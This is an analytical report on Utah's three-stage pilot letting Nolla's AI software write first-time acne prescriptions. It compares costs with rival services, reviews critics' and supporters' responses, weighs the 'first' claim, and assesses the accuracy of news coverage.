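Nolla has a clearer advantage on price, at least at first. Three months of the pilot cost about $15, which is $15 to $44 less than one Miiskin consultation. Over a year the gap can almost disappear. A patient who needed two consultations would pay Miiskin $60 to $118 or Doctronic $78, compared with $59.88 for Nolla. The human prescribers can also order pills, which Nolla's software can't. But Nolla's subscription includes weekly check-ins and free messages to a physician, so it may be better value for someone who needs a lot of advice.

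The pilot is likely to help most with cost, mainly for uninsured adults who would find $39 hard to pay. The benefit is smaller than the usual comparison with a $150 to $300 office visit implies.

### Named responses to the approval

Few people outside Nolla and the state have commented specifically on this approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised questions about federal law. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued that tools like Nolla's shouldn't practice medicine autonomously, according to a news digest that forum user Responsibility2nd reposted. The forum post is a weak source, but it is consistent with Whyte's earlier warnings about AI prescribing.

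The reply to Whyte's objection is that Nolla's software doesn't yet act alone. Boyd said in a statement that the pilot improves access "while maintaining rigorous oversight and safety". Whyte's objection applies directly to stage three, which neither answer addresses.

Named responses from dermatologists, dermatology societies, pharmacists' associations, patient groups and Utah legislators are hard to find. Nolla says practicing dermatologists reviewed the program's design before approval, but it doesn't seem to have named them. Utah's Medical Licensing Board doesn't appear to have taken a public position, although some of its members helped develop the pilot.

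Doctors may have said little about Nolla because they had already spent most of the year arguing about Doctronic, whose software renews blood thinners and heart drugs, and because eight acne creams are less alarming. Dermatologists' views would still be useful, since they know best how often a rash that looks like acne turns out to be something else. But they would lose business if the app succeeded, so their objections would need the same scrutiny as Nolla's claims.

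### General criticism of AI prescribing

Most of the criticism that reporters and readers now connect with Nolla was about refills. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Medical Board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. Doctronic replied that it had followed the process and that physicians reviewed every prescription, according to the same article. Some of these objections apply to Nolla more than others.

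Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association called the refill pilot "completely inappropriate", according to a MedPage Today report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. The American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, was more measured. It and its Utah chapter wrote to the Medical Board to express concern and ask it to push for strong safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The state and Doctronic gave much the same reply. The state can give that reply about Nolla's first stage too, but it will need a different one for the later stages.

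**Utah has in effect licensed a machine.** Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said of the refill pilot that "we have crossed a threshold" by giving something nonhuman a medical license, whatever people call it. The Office is right that its agreements don't license AI, but Bressman meant what the software does, and in stage three Nolla's AI will do work that otherwise requires a license.

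Sunil reported that Bressman doesn't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Nolla could answer that its software only has to choose among eight creams, while a doctor's training covers all of medicine. A narrower exam for the software would be fair, as long as it included the conditions that resemble acne.

**Patients lose a reason to see a doctor.** Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. A first visit about acne can serve the same purpose. A doctor might notice high blood pressure, or ask about irregular periods and find a hormonal disorder. The loss is small for someone who would never have made an appointment, and may be close to zero for a healthy 24-year-old, but it would be larger for anyone who used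 to see a doctor mainly because of their skin.

The same analysis criticized the lack of a plan for independent evaluation after launch and pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state has acted on both complaints. In slides for the Medical Board, Boyd reported that an outside evaluation of Doctronic had begun, that a third party would validate the company's data, and that changes to Doctronic's terms would clarify liability. Nolla's agreement goes further and bans such disclaimers for harm from the software's outputs. The critics seem to have improved Utah's later agreements, although the state rejected the call to suspend the first pilot.

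### General support for AI prescribing

Supporters of AI prescribing have also mostly discussed refills. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) argued that states should give responsible companies room to address rising costs and limited access to primary care. It called low-risk renewals "low-hanging fruit", because patients who stop taking their medicine often get sicker and cost more to treat. It also praised the exclusion of narcotics, stimulants and injections.

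Only part of this argument applies to acne. Nolla's creams are at least as mild as most of Doctronic's drugs, but missing a week of tretinoin doesn't lead to hospitalization, so the savings would be much smaller. The argument also depended on Doctronic's software only continuing treatments a doctor had started, while Nolla's writes first-time prescriptions.

In January, a legislator behind the law that created the mitigation agreements welcomed Doctronic's pilot as an example of "doctor, not device", the principle that automation should support human judgment rather than replace it. Nolla's first stage fits that principle reasonably well, but its third stage doesn't. It would be worth asking the law's supporters in the Legislature whether they still hold to it.

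### Whether the pilot is the first

Nolla claims its pilot is the first in the US in which a state regulator has authorized AI to issue initial prescriptions. The claim appears to be true, but only if all of its qualifications are kept.

Nolla's claim would be false without the word "initial". In January, Axios had already described Doctronic's renewals as the nation's first AI drug prescriptions, and Gizmodo called Utah the first state to let AI prescribe medication. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), published in the medical journal JAMA, gave Doctronic that title. Legion Health's pilot doesn't contradict Nolla's claim, because its software doesn't diagnose patients or start treatment, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported. Nolla isn't the first company to use AI for diagnosis under a Utah agreement,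 since Dentacor's software already helped diagnose dental conditions.

Nolla may be the first company to ask a state regulator for permission to have software write first prescriptions, but it may not be the first whose software does so. Many telehealth companies use software to draft treatment plans for a clinician to approve. If a clinician approves 200 of these plans a day without reading them, the software is in practice writing first prescriptions without any regulator's authorization.

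Utah seems to be the first state to authorize AI to write first-time prescriptions. The headline on Responsibility2nd's post goes further than the company by calling these the "World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions", a claim that would require checking every other country. The word "autonomous" is also premature if the pilot is still in stage one, as it probably is, because Nolla's software would not yet have sent a patient's prescription to a pharmacy by itself.

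### How accurate the coverage was

The most common error was to describe the pilot's last stage as if it had already begun. TechSpot wrote that Nolla "will begin offering" examinations and prescriptions without direct human oversight, but later explained that doctors must review the first 100. Sunil's article also describes the stages, but its headline leaves them out. The digest on Responsibility2nd's post describes prescriptions "without prior human review" but then says, within a few sentences, that two physicians approve each one.

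Reporters had made the same mistake in January. Fortune (2026) wrote that Doctronic's AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", but a physician had to approve every renewal in the first phase.

The phrase "without a doctor's visit" in Vohnoutka's headline is accurate, because patients don't have an appointment even when physicians check the result. The line below it, about an app that sends prescriptions straight to pharmacies, was probably wrong when the article appeared on 4 November, because stage two could not have started before 2 November.

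Bruce gave one of the best short descriptions on the day of the announcement. The article's summary mentioned physician oversight and three stages of review. But "physician oversight" will mislead readers who take it to mean that a doctor checks each case in stage three.

ABC News published its story at 12:28 p.m. on 7 October with a headline about a "Utah medical company". By 9:11 that evening, it had changed the headline and added a note that Nolla is based in New York City. Mid-Utah Radio's copy, posted the same day, still has the original wording, so some Utah readers may think the company is local.

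The table shows where five of the reports got their information.

| Report | Main sources | Outside view of Nolla's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Nolla's blog post | None |
| TechSpot | A Bloomberg report | None |
| Sunil | Nolla's press release, Bloomberg and other outlets | None; quotes Bressman on refills |
| KSL | Its own interviews with Boyd and Fadul | None |
| ASCO AI in Oncology | Nolla's press release and statements | Gerke, who spoke to the publication |

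ABC News attributed the claim of being first to Nolla, but its story was based on the company's blog post and doesn't establish whether the claim is true. KSL did more of its own reporting, though both people it quoted want the pilot to succeed. Sunil made clear that Bressman's quote came from the debate over the earlier pilot, but a hurried reader could still mistake it for a reaction to Nolla.

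ASCO AI in Oncology was the only one of the five to get an independent expert's view of this pilot, but it made errors about the launch date and the review schedule.

TechSpot added a warning about a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice and developed bromism, a poisoning that can cause psychiatric symptoms. The case is a good reason to be careful with general chatbots, but it has little to do with Nolla, whose software can only pick from a fixed list of creams. A story about rosacea mistaken for acne would have been more relevant.

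### "Approved" and the state's own praise

The reports that said Utah "approved" the pilot used fair shorthand for "permitted", but readers can easily take the word to mean the state tested the software and found it safe, as they would if the FDA approved a drug.

The state has made that misunderstanding more likely. Boyd called the pilot "a significant step forward" in using AI to improve access, in a statement that appeared alongside quotes from Nolla's executives. Nolla's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars the company from implying a state endorsement, but Boyd gave the state's own favorable opinion of the program before it had produced any results. Boyd could have said that Utah was testing whether the software works, which would have been just as newsworthy and more consistent with the agreement.

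### Responses in other states

As of early December 2026, no other state seems to have copied Nolla's pilot or cited it as a reason for a new law. Two months is a short time for a state legislature to act, and most don't meet in the autumn.

Interest in AI prescribing was spreading to other states before Utah approved Nolla's acne pilot. Doctronic was in talks with Texas, Arizona and Missouri in January, according to Gizmodo. Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa had also advanced licensing bills (House Bill 945 and HSB 766) that call for audits and cover AI systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Both bills go further than Utah's temporary agreements.

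To copy Utah, a state would need a law that allows medical licensing rules to be suspended and a licensing agency willing to suspend them. States with an AI "sandbox" don't necessarily have either, because the term also covers programs that only let state employees try AI. TechBuzz News (2026) listed Arizona, Texas and Wyoming as states with sandboxes. Government Technology described Arizona's as a place for state agencies to experiment with AI alongside vendors, and New Jersey's as a tool that about 20% of state workers were using.

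Nolla already sells its clinician-reviewed service in most of the country, so it could ask another state's regulator to let it reduce the clinician's role in that service. The regulator could read Utah's agreement today but would have no published results to judge the agreement by.
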